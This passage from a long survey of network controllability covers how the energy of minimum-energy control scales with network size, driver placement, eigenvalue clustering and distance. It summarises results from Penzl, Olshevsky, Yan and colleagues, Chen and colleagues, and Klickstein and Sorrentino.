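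Engineers who simulate large systems, such as heat flow or electrical circuits, often have to solve the Lyapunov equation for W. Even storing W is difficult when n is in the tens of thousands. Around 2000, they noticed that the eigenvalues of W usually decay very fast when B has few columns. This helped them because a matrix with only a few sizeable eigenvalues has a compact approximation.

Penzl (2000), in *Eigenvalue Decay Bounds for Solutions of Lyapunov Equations*, proved a bound on the drop for stable symmetric A. Let κ be the fastest decay rate in the network divided by the slowest, and number the eigenvalues of W from largest to smallest. Then, for every whole number k with mk < n,

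eigenvalue number mk + 1, divided by the largest ≤ P²,

where P is the product, over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1, of the factors (κˢ − 1)/(κˢ + 1) with s = (2j + 1)/(2k).

Penzl's proof builds an approximation to W in k rounds. Each round adds at most m to the approximation's rank and multiplies the error in a direction with decay rate r by ((p − r)/(p + r))², where p is a positive number chosen for that round. This factor is below 1 and is zero when p equals r. Spacing the k values of p evenly on a logarithmic scale between the slowest and fastest rates makes the error small in every direction. After k rounds the approximation has rank at most mk. Any matrix of that rank differs from W by at least W's (mk + 1)th largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue is no larger than the error.

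The bound carries over to the stepwise model. If all eigenvalues of A lie between −λ and λ, κ is at most ((1 + λ)/(1 − λ))², which is 361 for λ = 0.9. The largest eigenvalue of W is at most 1/(1 − λ²), so Penzl's ratio converts into a lower limit on the worst-case energy, and the two limits can stand side by side:

| λ | Nodes per driver | Limit from the 2014 theorem | Limit from Penzl's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
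| 0.5 | 10 | 197,000 | 36 million |
| 0.5 | 100 | 3 × 10⁵⁹ | 3 × 10⁸⁷ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.27 | 176 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.2 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10³⁴ |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.15 | 1 × 10¹⁸ |

Both columns give valid bounds, but the older bound is far stronger. It shows that keeping the worst-case energy to one million when λ = 0.9 requires drivers at 5% of the nodes, rather than the 1.34% given by the 2014 formula. At λ = 0.99 and 100 nodes per driver, the 2014 formula imposes practically no limit, although the energy exceeds 10¹⁸.

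The gap arises because the 2014 proof accounts for the fading of early inputs but assumes that all of each input's remaining strength acts in the one direction that late inputs cannot reach. In a symmetric network, early inputs act mostly in directions that later ones already cover.

Penzl also anticipated Sun and Motter's point about numerical rank, and used it to explain why some algorithms that relied on the inverse of W had problems.

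Two years later, Antoulas, Sorensen and Zhou (2002), in *On the decay rate of Hankel singular values and related issues*, extended the analysis to diagonalizable matrices that need not be symmetric. Baker, Embree and Sabino (2014), in *Fast singular value decay for Lyapunov solutions with nonnormal coefficients*, restate their result. For a single input of unit strength, the smallest eigenvalue of W is at most cond(V)² times

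1/(2|Re λₙ|) · ∏ |λₙ − λⱼ|²/|λₙ + λ̄ⱼ|², with j running from 1 to n − 1.

Here λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of A, in an order the theorem prescribes, and the bar marks the complex conjugate. Each factor measures the gap between two eigenvalues relative to the sum of their decay rates. For the two colleagues in the first section, the eigenvalues are −1 and −3 and the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The formula gives 1/6 · (2/4)² = 1/24, so the worst-case energy is at least 24. The exact value is 60.8. The formula also explains the inverse-square law in the newsletter example, because the factor for the two readers contains the square of the difference between their rates.

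The product has n − 1 factors below 1, so it shrinks exponentially as n grows if the factors stay bounded away from 1. Pasqualetti and colleagues cite Antoulas, Sorensen and Zhou and say their own theorem agrees with that work. They added the question of how many nodes must receive an input to keep the energy manageable.

In a physical medium such as a heated rod, the eigenvalues decay somewhat more slowly than exponentially. A finer grid adds patterns that fade ever faster, so κ has no upper limit. Grubisic and Kressner (2014) proved in *On the eigenvalue decay of solutions to operator Lyapunov equations* that the k-th eigenvalue of such systems falls exponentially in the square root of k. Lazar and Zuazua (2024) have since bounded the decay for heat flow both above and below in *Eigenvalue bounds for the Gramian operator of the heat equation*.

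### Clustered eigenvalues and long waits

The 2014 theorem relies on the effects of inputs fading over time, so it needs many eigenvalues well inside the unit circle. Olshevsky asked what happens when the eigenvalues are only close together. If all n eigenvalues of a diagonalizable matrix are equal and the number of driver nodes, m, is less than n, the network is uncontrollable, so it should be nearly uncontrollable when the eigenvalues are almost equal.

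Olshevsky's first bound applies at the earliest time control is possible, after ⌈n/m⌉ steps. With a single driver, the first input has by then passed through the network n − 1 times, so its effect is Aⁿ⁻¹B. The later inputs can produce any combination of B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻²B. How much the first input adds depends on how closely a polynomial of degree n − 2 can approximate zⁿ⁻¹ at the eigenvalues of A. If the approximation is close, the first input adds almost nothing and W is almost singular.

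For eigenvalues confined to a given region of the complex plane, the best possible error falls or grows like the n-th power of the region's logarithmic capacity. The capacity of a disc is its radius, and that of an interval on the real line is a quarter of its length. At the earliest possible moment, the smallest eigenvalue of W shrinks roughly as the capacity to the power 2n/m, multiplied by cond(V)². The control energy therefore grows exponentially with n/m whenever the capacity is below 1, even if the region lies outside the unit circle. For example, the capacity is only 0.75 for a symmetric network with all its eigenvalues between 1 and 4, although the network is unstable in every direction but the slowest. For a symmetric network of 100 nodes with one driver and eigenvalues between −0.9 and 0.9, the capacity is 0.45, and reaching the hardest state in 100 steps takes an energy of at least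 10⁶⁸.

One of Olshevsky's examples wrongly gives a much faster decay for eigenvalues inside an equilateral triangle of side 2 (0.133ⁿ) than for those inside a disc of equal area (0.552ⁿ). The triangle figure uses a capacity of 0.18 times the side, but the paper's formula for regular polygons gives 0.42 times the side. This changes the triangle's decay to about 0.71ⁿ, which makes the disc the harder case.

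Olshevsky's second bound shows that waiting can make up for a shortage of drivers only if the wait is very long. It covers symmetric networks whose eigenvalues may lie anywhere from −1 to 1, where some patterns hardly fade. Over that interval, a polynomial of degree d approximates z^t with an error of at most 2e^(−d²/(2t)). A degree of a few times √t is therefore enough, and inputs from t steps ago add almost nothing new until t approaches (n/m)². With 10,000 nodes, one driver and at least half of the eigenvalues in that interval, the worst-case energy after 250,000 steps is at least about 10³⁷. After a million steps the bound drops to about 6,300. Olshevsky conjectured that this bound is nearly tight, so that for some symmetric networks a wait only slightly longer than n² steps would bring the worst-case energy down to 1.

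### Why a fixed share of drivers can be enough

All these results set lower limits on energy, so they don't establish whether energy can stay bounded in a growing network if the number of drivers grows in proportion. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed an input they call the decoupled control law to prove that it can in certain networks.

Divide a network with two-way links into clusters. A boundary node is one that has a link to another cluster. Make every boundary node a driver, and add further drivers where a cluster would not be controllable on its own. The input to cluster i is then

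uᵢ(t) = vᵢ(t) − Σⱼ Bᵢ′Aᵢⱼxⱼ(t),

where Aᵢⱼ contains the links from cluster j to cluster i. The first term, vᵢ, is the cheapest input that would bring cluster i to its part of the target if the cluster stood alone. The second cancels whatever arrives from the neighbouring clusters. Full cancellation is possible because every link from outside ends at a boundary node, and every boundary node has its own input. Each cluster then behaves as if someone had cut its outside links.

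The energy stays bounded for two reasons. First, the clusters share one unit of distance. If the part of the target that lies in cluster i has length αᵢ, the squares of these lengths add up to 1. Let Λ be the worst-case energy of the costliest cluster on its own. Then vᵢ takes at most Λαᵢ², and all the vᵢ together take at most Λ, however many clusters there are. Second, each cluster has to cancel only the signals of its immediate neighbours, and in a stable cluster those signals are limited. For symmetric networks with stable clusters, the total is

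energy ≤ Λ(1 + s)²/(1 − λ̄)²,

where s is the largest combined strength of the links between one cluster and its neighbours, and λ̄ is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of any cluster on its own. The size of the whole network does not appear.

In one example, the network is a ring, and each node's next state is one sixth of the sum of its own current state and those of its two neighbours. The ring is divided into clusters of four consecutive nodes, and the two end nodes of each cluster are drivers, so half of all nodes are drivers. With Λ = 36 for a single cluster, s = 1/3 and λ̄ = 0.44, the limit is about 200 for a ring of any length.

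The energy actually needed is lower still, and two steps are enough to reach any state. Every undriven node is next to exactly one driver. At the first step, the controller puts six times the value desired for the undriven node on that driver, and a sixth of it reaches the undriven node. At the second step, the controller corrects the drivers themselves. The first step contributes 6², or 36, to the worst-case energy, and the correction brings the total to about 40, whether the ring has 12 nodes or 12 million. For a ring of 200 nodes with only two drivers, the 2014 theorem shows that the worst-case energy exceeds 3 × 10⁵⁹.

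The placement of the drivers matters as much as their number. In small rings of this kind, Pasqualetti and colleagues checked by computer that no other placement of equally many drivers does better. When they placed the same number at random, the energy rose with the length of the ring. Random placement tends to leave longer stretches without a driver in a longer ring, and the stretch that needs the most energy determines the worst case for the whole ring. The energy also rose when they kept the number of clusters fixed and enlarged the clusters.

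The construction requires few driver nodes only if the network has natural clusters with few links between them. In a random network with ten links per node, almost any division into small clusters would make most nodes boundary nodes, and the controller would have to drive nearly every node.

For networks without an obvious division, the same paper offers a procedure that repeatedly finds the cluster that is hardest to control, splits it in two where its connections are weakest, and drives the nodes along the cut. The paper tests it on a model of a power grid with 118 nodes, a network of 86 authors and a simulated epidemic on 105 nodes. In all three, the worst-case energy dropped abruptly once the number of drivers passed a threshold, much as control in Sun and Motter's simulations suddenly began to succeed. The procedure needed less energy than placing drivers at random or choosing those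 that maximize the trace of W, and its advantage was greatest when there were many drivers.

Decoupling also eases the rounding problem, because the controller inverts one small Gramian per cluster instead of the large one for the whole network. Computing the minimum-energy input for a whole network takes effort that grows at least as fast as the cube of n. But the controller still computes vᵢ in advance, so a real application would also need feedback, according to the paper.

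### Where the theorem gives little information

The 2014 bound contains cond(V)², so it becomes useless when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel. In the paper's opening example, a chain with weights of 1/2, A has only one independent eigenvector, so it is not diagonalizable and the theorem does not apply. A variant of the proof does cover this case. Bof, Baggio and Zampieri (2015), in *On the Role of Network Centrality in the Controllability of Complex Networks*, describe the 2014 result in terms of the norm of A, the largest factor by which one step can stretch any state. If the norm is below 1, it can replace λ in the symmetric bound, without using eigenvectors. For the chain, the norm is 1/2 and the bound is 0.75 × 4ⁿ⁻¹, only a quarter below the exact energy.

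Bof and colleagues also found a replacement for cond(V) in stable networks where no link has a negative weight and every node can reach every other. For each node, they take the ratio of how strongly it feeds the network's slowest-fading pattern to how strongly that pattern shows up at the node. The exponential limit still holds with a modest constant if this ratio is similar for all nodes, but it may again be uninformative if the ratio varies enormously.

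Control can still take a lot of energy when the bound sets no limit. Baker and colleagues studied two nodes that both decay at rate 1, with a one-way link of strength α between them. For any nonzero α, the matrix is not diagonalizable and cond(V) is in effect infinite. With the most favourable input for each α, the ratio of W's smaller eigenvalue to its larger one rises as α²/4 until the two are equal at α = 2, then falls as 4/α². At α = 20 the ratio is 0.01. Earlier bounds had all suggested that the eigenvalues would keep getting closer to equal as the matrix became less symmetric.

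The eigenvalues of A don't determine whether control energy grows exponentially either. Penzl proved that for practically any set of stable eigenvalues and any positive definite matrix, some network with those eigenvalues and one input has that matrix as its Gramian. The input in this construction may enter at more than one node. Whether a network that is far from normal avoids exponential growth therefore depends on how its links are arranged, which researchers worked out over the following years.

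In continuous time, the exponential limit does not hold for all normal networks. Penzl computed a case in which one input drives 101 states that all decay at rate 1 but oscillate at widely different speeds. When the fastest oscillation was 1,000 times the decay rate, the eigenvalues of W were almost equal. The controller can exploit this only by varying the input as fast as the states oscillate. If the input changes just once per unit of time, the stepwise model applies. Its eigenvalues all have magnitude e⁻¹, about 0.37, so the exponential limit holds again.

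Finally, the theorem guarantees a high energy only for the hardest direction and doesn't establish how many others require little. The average over all directions also grows exponentially, but a particular target may take very little energy. In the chain with weights of 1/2, any state at unit distance that involves only the first five nodes takes an energy of at most 256, even if another million nodes follow.

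## Cheap and expensive directions, 2015

Gang Yan, first author of the 2012 study of control times, next worked with a larger team that included Liu, Slotine and Barabási on how energy is distributed over all directions, not just the hardest. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks*, calculated the energy along each of the n axes of the ellipsoid of reachable states. They found three regimes, which rest on different kinds of evidence:

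| Driver nodes | Spread of the n energies | Highest energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n | same distribution as the decay rates, E^(−γ) in scale-free networks | about n^(1/(γ−1)) | exact formula, plus a known law for the decay rates |
| m of n | about n/m separate bands | about e^(n/m) | numerical |
| One | even on a logarithmic scale | about e^n | derivation with two simplifying assumptions, plus numerical tests |

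The results describe how the energy scales. The notation e^n, for example, stands for exponential growth at a rate that differs between networks.

### How decay rates enter the Gramian

Yan and colleagues consider stable symmetric networks with unlimited control time. The eigenvectors of A are then n perpendicular patterns, each fading at its own rate without changing shape. The rates, from slowest to fastest, are λ₁ to λₙ, so the eigenvalues of A are −λ₁ to −λₙ. V_hi is the entry of pattern i at node h.

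A unit pulse at driver node h excites pattern i with strength V_hi, of which V_hi e^(−λᵢt) is left after a time t. The Gramian adds up products of these remainders. If the patterns serve as coordinates, its entry in row i and column j is

Dᵢⱼ × ∫ e^(−(λᵢ+λⱼ)t) dt = Dᵢⱼ/(λᵢ + λⱼ),

where Dᵢⱼ is the sum of V_hi V_hj over all driver nodes h. The driver terms D thus contain everything that depends on the choice of drivers, and the matrix K with entries 1/(λᵢ + λⱼ) depends only on the decay rates. Duan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Energy cost for controlling complex networks*, derive the same product for a limited time T, which multiplies each entry of K by 1 − e^(−(λᵢ+λⱼ)T).

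Two patterns with similar decay rates have nearly identical rows in K. For rates of 9 and 10, the diagonal entries are 1/18 and 1/20, and the entry that connects the two patterns is 1/19. x′Kx is about 1/9.5 for the direction that raises both patterns equally, but about 1/6,840 for the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The newsletter editor in the earlier example had the same difficulty with readers who forget at similar rates. When there are many patterns, each row of K is also close to a combination of several others, so the smallest eigenvalue of K is far lower than the smallest eigenvalue for any single pair.

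A five-node network shows how quickly this effect grows. Suppose its decay rates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its single driver node takes an equal part in all five patterns.

| Direction, from easiest to hardest | Energy, drivers at all five nodes | Energy, one driver |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4.7 |
| Second | 4 | 61 |
| Third | 6 | 1,490 |
| Fourth | 8 | 67,000 |
| Fifth | 10 | 7.3 million |

### Drivers at every node

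If every node is a driver, D is the identity matrix and the n energies are 2λ₁ to 2λₙ, so the fastest decay rate limits how much energy any direction needs. Duan and colleagues add that when the control time T is very short, every direction needs energy of about 1/T, regardless of the network's links.

Yan and colleagues let each node return to rest at a rate equal to the total weight of its links plus a small constant, 0.25 in their simulations. In the easiest direction, all nodes then move together, which takes an energy of 0.5. The hardest direction mainly involves the nodes with the most links. In a scale-free network, the decay rates follow the same power law as the numbers of links, a result the paper takes from earlier work. The energies therefore follow it too, and the highest grows as n^(1/(γ−1)), slower than n whenever γ is above 2. For a million nodes, this factor is 1,000 at γ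 = 3 and 10,000 at γ = 2.5.

Six of the nine real networks in this test followed the predicted power law, including air routes, the Internet and human protein interactions. The other three were the US power grid, a network of Norwegian companies and a map of brain activity. In these three, the number of links varies less from node to node, and the energies stayed within a narrow range, as they did in random networks. *Controllability Gramian Spectra of Random Networks* (Preciado and Rahimian, 2016) uses random matrix theory to derive the moments of the Gramian's eigenvalue distribution for random networks, and in some cases the whole distribution.

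### One driver node

With a single driver h, the driver terms are V_hi V_hj, typically about 1/n in size. Yan and colleagues treat them as a small perturbation, work out the spectrum of W from K alone, and assume that the decay rates are evenly spaced. The number of directions with energy near E is then proportional to 1/(1 + E), or about 1/E when E is large.

A density of 1/E means that each tenfold range of energy contains the same number of directions, so as many take between 10 and 100 units as between 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. Each additional node extends the range by a roughly constant factor, so the highest energy grows exponentially with n. In the five-node example, the steps are only roughly even, rising from a factor of 13 to 108.

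The first assumption causes little error in many networks. Baggio shows in *Sandwich Bounds for Gramian and Hankel Spectra* that each eigenvalue of W equals the corresponding eigenvalue of K multiplied by a number between the smallest and the largest V_hi². In a chain with two-way links and a driver at one end, these squares lie between 8/(n + 1)³ and 2/(n + 1), so they change the energies by at most a power of n, which is minor next to exponential growth. If some pattern is very weak at the driver, the highest energy can be higher than the value calculated from K.

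The assumption of equal gaps is harder to justify. Yan and colleagues argue that the gaps are equal in extremely uneven networks (γ near 0) and in very even ones (γ very large), and therefore treat them as equal in between. But most scale-free networks studied have γ between 2 and 3. For γ = 3 and 1,000 nodes, the paper's approximation for the decay rates gives a gap of about 0.0005 between the two slowest patterns and about 9 between the two fastest. For such networks, the evidence for an even spread comes from the simulations, not the derivation.

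The simulations covered scale-free and random model networks and nine real networks, including email traffic, phone calls between countries, a power grid and the cortex of a cat. In each, the energies spanned more than a hundred orders of magnitude and fitted the predicted even spread reasonably well. In the journal version of Yan and colleagues' paper, the energy axes go up to 10¹²⁰ for some networks and 10²⁷⁰ for others.

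At that scale, the difference between 10¹⁰⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ doesn't matter in practice, and it is more useful to count the directions in which a controller has enough energy to steer the network. If the energies are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 10²⁰⁰, an energy of 10⁶ is enough for about 3% of the directions and 10¹² for about 6%. Adding nodes without adding drivers hardly changes the number of directions within reach, so their share shrinks.

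For the two-way chain, Baggio has proved upper and lower limits on the energy needed in each direction. When the directions are ranked from easiest to hardest, any direction at a fixed fraction of the list, such as the halfway point, needs energy that grows exponentially with n. The easiest log n directions need energy that grows only as a power of n. The proof covers a single input, and Baggio leaves several inputs to future work.

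### Bands of energy with several drivers

Between these two extremes, Yan and colleagues found that the energies fall into bands separated by gaps. There were two bands with drivers at half of the nodes, four with drivers at a quarter, and five with drivers at a fifth. The paper gives the number of bands as the integer part of n/m, although rounding up better fits its statement that drivers at 60% of the nodes produce two. The logarithm of the energy rises by about the same amount from one band to the next, so the highest energy grows as e^(n/m). This matched calculations for six real networks, including the North European power grid and the metabolism of a worm.

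The first band contains about as many directions as there are drivers, and its upper edge hardly moved when Yan and colleagues changed the number of drivers. A short calculation explains why the energy for these directions stays low. Take any unit state x in which only driver nodes differ from rest. A pulse at the drivers produces x at once, and what remains of it along x after a time t is at least e^(−λₙt). Integrating its square over time gives x′Wx ≥ 1/(2λₙ). The m drivers provide m independent such directions, so at least m eigenvalues of W are at least 1/(2λₙ). At least m directions therefore take an energy of at most 2λₙ, the highest energy needed when every node is a driver.

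The higher bands are easiest to picture in a network made of separate parts. If two copies of the five-node network are left unlinked, with one driver in each, every energy in the one-driver column occurs twice. This makes five bands of two, and the highest energy is still 7.3 million. A ten-node network with decay rates from 1 to 10 and a single driver, which again has an equal part in every pattern, needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ for its hardest direction.

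In connected networks, the bands have a rigorous basis when the control time T is short. The eigenvalues of W in the first group then shrink in proportion to T, those in the second to T³, those in the third to T⁵, and so on. According to Trélat and Zuazua, who call this structure classical, each group has one eigenvalue for every new independent direction that the corresponding block of Kalman's matrix adds. B usually adds m directions, AB another m, and so on until all n are covered. Halving a short control time therefore doubles the energy in the first band, multiplies it by eight in the second and by 32 in the third.

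With unlimited time, mathematicians have proved that the energy must rise, but not that it rises in separate bands. Beckermann and Townsend (2016), in *On the singular values of matrices with displacement structure*, prove a general theorem that applies to W because W solves the Lyapunov equation, in which BB′ has rank m. With κ again the fastest decay rate divided by the slowest, it gives

eigenvalue number j + mk ≤ 4e^(−π²k/ln(4κ)) × eigenvalue number j.

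Penzl's earlier bound related each eigenvalue only to the largest one, whereas this theorem relates any two that are a multiple of m places apart. For κ = 100, the energy ten bands further up is at least 3.5 million times higher.

For scale-free networks, the theorem's lower bound on energy grows slightly more slowly than e^(n/m). The fastest decay rate in these networks rises as a power of n, so ln(4κ) grows with log n, and the bound grows only exponentially in n/(m log n).

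Beckermann and Townsend also saw the bands when they computed the singular values of a related family of matrices. For these matrices, the right-hand side of the equation has rank 2, as it does for a network with two drivers. The singular values fell in steps, with two values in each step. The bound has the same steps, but they wrote that they had little insight into why the actual values did too.

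### Does the distribution of links explain the spectrum?

Real networks have structure beyond the number of links at each node. For example, a person's friends often know each other, and hubs may link mostly to other hubs or mostly to nodes with few links. To test whether such structure affects the energies, Yan and colleagues rewired each network at random while keeping every node's number of links. This removed the clustering, the communities and the correlations between neighbours' numbers of links. The energies still followed the predictions for drivers at all nodes and for one driver, and the highest energy still fell exponentially as they added drivers. The presence of many nodes with just one link did not change these results either. Yan and colleagues concluded that the distribution of links is the main factor determining the energies.

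That conclusion is well supported when all nodes are drivers, but it depends partly on the choice of decay rates. Each node's decay rate depends on the total weight of its links, so hubs return to rest quickly, even after rewiring. If all nodes decayed at the same rate, the number of links would affect the spectrum only through the links themselves.

With one driver, the predicted 1/E spread doesn't depend on γ, and the paper describes the spread as almost independent of network structure. The agreement after rewiring therefore suggests that clustering and communities matter little, but it doesn't show that the distribution of links matters much. All of these networks were symmetric, so the test does not cover one-way links.

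### Directions that are hard to steer are hard to observe

The same mathematics limits how well an observer can infer the state of a network by measuring a few nodes. The 2014 theorem implied that some initial states leave almost no signal at the measured nodes. Yan and colleagues calculated the resulting error when the measurements are noisy.

Suppose an observer measures the driver nodes of a symmetric network, with white noise of unit strength in each measurement, and wants to estimate the state in which the network started. The observability Gramian adds up the signal that each initial state produces at the sensors:

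W_o = ∫ e^(A′t) BB′ e^(At) dt.

The best estimate is correct on average, and its variance along a unit vector x is x′W_o⁻¹x. Because A = A′, W_o equals W, so the variance in any direction equals the energy needed to steer the network one unit in that direction from the same nodes.

In the example of the two colleagues, an observer who hears only the first colleague can estimate that colleague's initial opinion with a variance of 8 and the second's with a variance of 56. Hearing both reduces each variance to 4. Listening longer eventually stops helping because the initial opinions fade. In a large network, the variance in the worst direction grows as e^n with one sensor and as e^(n/m) with m sensors. If the variance is 10¹⁰⁰, the noise would have to be 10⁵⁰ times weaker to reduce the error to about one unit.

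When links are one-way, steering a network and observing it from the same nodes can differ in difficulty. Steering a directed network from certain nodes is as hard as observing the network with all its arrows reversed from those nodes. In the one-way chain 1 → 2 → … → n, an input at node 1 can reach every node, but a sensor there detects nothing that happens at later nodes.

The duality also means that a smaller model can closely reproduce a network's responses. If someone both steers and measures the five-node network at its single driver, a model with only three states gives almost the same responses. For a steady oscillating input of unit size at any frequency, a standard error bound that Baggio restates limits the difference to 0.00003, while the network's largest response is 0.46. The two directions that take the most energy to reach contribute almost nothing to the measurements. Engineers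 use the shared mathematics to choose where to place actuators and sensors. *Spectral Decomposition of Discrete-Time Controllability Gramian and Its Inverse via System Eigenvalues* (2026) cites earlier work that applied a product formula of this kind to both.

### Can expensive directions protect a system?

Yan and colleagues suggest that inaccessible directions may be useful, as "a natural mechanism to avoid undesirable states". They add that many systems, such as those controlling gene expression or bodily movement, need to work in only a few dimensions. If those dimensions take little energy to control, the high energy needed in the others doesn't hinder the system and may keep it out of undesirable states.

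Trélat and Zuazua mention in another context that if white noise of unit strength enters at the drivers instead of a chosen input, W is the covariance matrix of the network's state. The variance along each axis is then one divided by the energy needed to steer along it. Such noise therefore moves the network only about a thousandth of a unit along a direction that takes an energy of a million.

However, this protection covers only disturbances that enter at the driver nodes. Noise that reaches every node acts like an input at every node, so no direction requires more energy than 2λₙ. Which directions require the most energy depends on the decay rates and the position of the drivers, not on which states are harmful. A dangerous state may therefore take little energy to reach, while the state that would repair the damage takes a lot. Yan and colleagues did not test whether the states that cells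 or nervous systems need to avoid lie along high-energy directions.

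## How cost depends on distance and on the number of targets, 2015 to 2025

The spectrum of energies shows how many directions require a lot of energy, but not which nodes are responsible. From 2015 on, several groups studied how the energy depends on how far a signal has to travel from the drivers and on how many nodes the controller has to bring to a prescribed state.

### The fewest drivers and the least practical control

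Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, generated directed random and scale-free networks and chose the drivers by the matching method of 2011. They calculated the condition number of W, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. They counted a network as practically uncontrollable if this ratio exceeded 10¹², because of the rounding errors Sun and Motter had described.

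One study varied how often a link ran from the better-connected of its two nodes to the other. The networks needed the fewest drivers when both directions were about equally common, but practical control also failed most often in that range. With an average of four links per node, only about one random network in ten passed the test for practical control in the worst case. With six or eight links, almost none passed over most of the range.

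The number of drivers doesn't fully explain these failures. Networks whose links mostly ran towards well-connected nodes had the same number of drivers as networks whose links mostly ran away from them, but the share that passed differed between the two groups. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for a structural cause.

### The longest control chain

The paths in a matching do not measure a node's actual distance from an input, because signals also spread through the other links. Chen and colleagues defined a control chain as the shortest path from a driver to another node, and the *longest control chain* as the longest of these paths. They argued that energy rises so steeply with chain length that the longest chain accounts for nearly all of the total.

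They reported that a one-way chain of more than seven nodes exceeds the limit of 10¹². Seven nodes are enough by the exact formula for such a chain, because moving only the last node in one unit of time takes an energy of 5.8 × 10¹² and the largest eigenvalue of W is above 1.

The published version, *Energy scaling and reduction in controlling complex networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2016), uses these chains to explain why energies vary so much between similar networks. Among networks whose energy could be computed, the share with energy near E fell as E^(−1.5). Under this law, energies above 10¹⁰ are only ten times rarer than energies above 10⁸, and without an upper cutoff the average energy would be infinite. The law describes variation between networks, unlike Yan and colleagues' 1/E law, which describes the different directions within one network.

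The exponent follows from two observations. The probability that the longest chain has L nodes falls roughly as e^(−bL), and the energy of such a chain rises roughly as e^(cL). Substituting one into the other gives a density proportional to

E^(−(1 + b/c)).

In the simulations, b was about half of c. Each node added to a chain therefore multiplied the energy by some factor and divided the frequency of chains of that length by about the square root of that factor. If the chains did not interact, the energies would cluster around one value for each length. Chen and colleagues found that random links between just two chains spread the energies into a smooth distribution with the same exponent.

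### A second input in the middle of the chain

If long chains cause the high energy, breaking them should lower it. Chen and colleagues added one input near the middle of a one-way chain, and the energy fell by nearly seven orders of magnitude. The exact formula gives a similar drop for the seven-node chain. With a second input at node 4, the controller can leave the first three nodes at rest and move the last node as if it were the end of a four-node chain. This reduces the energy from 5.8 × 10¹² to 100,800.

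They also modelled an electrical circuit with seven resistors and seven capacitors in a row. Its physical energy and control energy were of similar size, and feeding one extra current into a capacitor reduced the energy by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

In random networks, the effect of the extra inputs depended strongly on their position. Among networks whose longest chain had five nodes, inputs in the middle of the longest chains removed almost all of the control energy in nearly 40% of cases, compared with 2% for the same number of inputs at random nodes.

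Fifteen of the 17 real networks in the published version needed unrealistically high energies with the drivers chosen by matching. Some nodes never reached their targets at any energy. A few of these had a link to themselves but none from any other node, so no signal could get to them. Chen and colleagues first made all such nodes drivers, and only then broke the longest chains. The preprint gives the energies:

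| Network | Nodes | Drivers | Energy | Inputs added mid-chain | Energy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College students | 32 | 6 | 7.9 × 10¹⁰ | 3 | 250,000 |
| Prison inmates | 67 | 36 | 23 million | 1 | 4,600 |
| Logic circuit | 512 | 200 | 4.1 billion | 13 | 3.1 million |
| Protein 1 | 95 | 67 | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 7 | 850 |
| Protein 2 | 53 | 13 | 3.7 billion | 2 | 900 million |

The few inputs in the fifth column were added to existing drivers, which made up between 19% and 83% of nodes across the 17 networks. In the second protein network, the method reduced the energy only by a factor of four.

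Chain length appears to be only part of the explanation for these figures. The longest chain in the first protein network has three nodes, and moving the end of an isolated one-way chain of that length takes an energy of 720, far less than the network's 1.9 × 10¹⁰. Steering a citation network with a longest chain of five nodes took only about 2,000. These mismatches may arise partly because the definition covers every pair of driver and node, so a node counts as distant if it is far from one driver even when it is right next to another. Another possible reason is that nodes at the same distance can receive almost the same signal, and steering them apart then takes a lot of energy, as it did for the two newsletter readers.

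### Energy against distance

*Control Distance and Energy Scaling of Complex Networks* (Klickstein and Sorrentino, 2018) isolates the effect of distance by using one driver node and one target node. Only the target has to reach a prescribed state, and all other nodes may end up anywhere. With unlimited time, moving target node i by one unit takes energy 1/Wᵢᵢ, where Wᵢᵢ is the target's diagonal entry in W. In the example of the two colleagues, moving the second one takes an energy of 24 if the first may end up with any opinion, and 56 if the first has to return to rest.

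They solved this problem exactly for an endless line of nodes with two-way links of strength 1, in which every node returns to rest at the same rate r. At a distance of ℓ links from the driver, the energy is

E = 1 / ∫ e^(−2rt) I_ℓ(2t)² dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

The function I_ℓ, a modified Bessel function, adds up all the routes by which a pulse can travel the ℓ links in time t, including routes that double back. The exponential accounts for decay on the way. The formula gives these energies:

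| Distance from driver to target | Energy, r = 3 | Energy, r = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 71 | 1,290 |
| 2 | 650 | 80,700 |
| 3 | 5,340 | 4.5 million |
| 4 | 41,900 | 240 million |
| 5 | 319,000 | 13 billion |

When nodes return to rest faster, less of the signal passes through each link, and the energy rises more steeply with distance. At long distances, each extra link multiplies the energy by (r + √(r² − 4))²/4, which is about 6.9 for r = 3 and 47 for r = 7. For large r, this factor is close to r². In the stepwise chain with weights of 1/2, the factor was 4.

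The endless line approximates the worst case for other networks with the same r. If all links have positive weights, an extra link can only strengthen the signal at the target, so the network that needs the most energy is a bare path with the driver at one end and the target at the other. The formula underestimates the energy for such a path, because in an endless line some signals pass the target and come back. For two linked nodes with r = 3, the formula gives 71, while the exact energy is 96.

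Klickstein and Sorrentino tested the formula on every pair of nodes in four networks. Its predictions were close to the highest energy at each distance in a random and a scale-free network of 300 nodes. They were much too high at long distances in a network where every node had exactly three links. In the North European power grid they were usually too high and very rarely too low, probably because the grid has dead ends that resemble the bare path. In all four networks, most pairs needed about a tenth of the predicted energy or less.

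In each network, r was chosen so that the slowest pattern decayed at rate 1, which raises the energy needed to control networks with hubs. If a hub has 100 links, r must be at least 11, because the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is at least √100, or 10. Far from the driver, each additional link of distance then multiplies the predicted energy by almost 120, even in parts of the network that are not near the hub. If only the hub decayed quickly, the energy elsewhere could be much lower.

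### Why parallel paths help

Most pairs of nodes need less energy than the formula predicts, partly because several shortest paths connect them. Signals that travel along five separate paths of equal length add up at the target, which makes the response at least about five times as strong. Because energy depends on the square of the input, the energy needed falls by a factor of about 25 or more.

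Klickstein and Sorrentino studied a "balloon" network, in which several equally long branches leave the driver and meet again at the target. With r = 7 and at least five branches, the energy was roughly that of a single path one link shorter. The match is only approximate, since removing a link from a single path reduces the energy by a factor of about 50 to 60.

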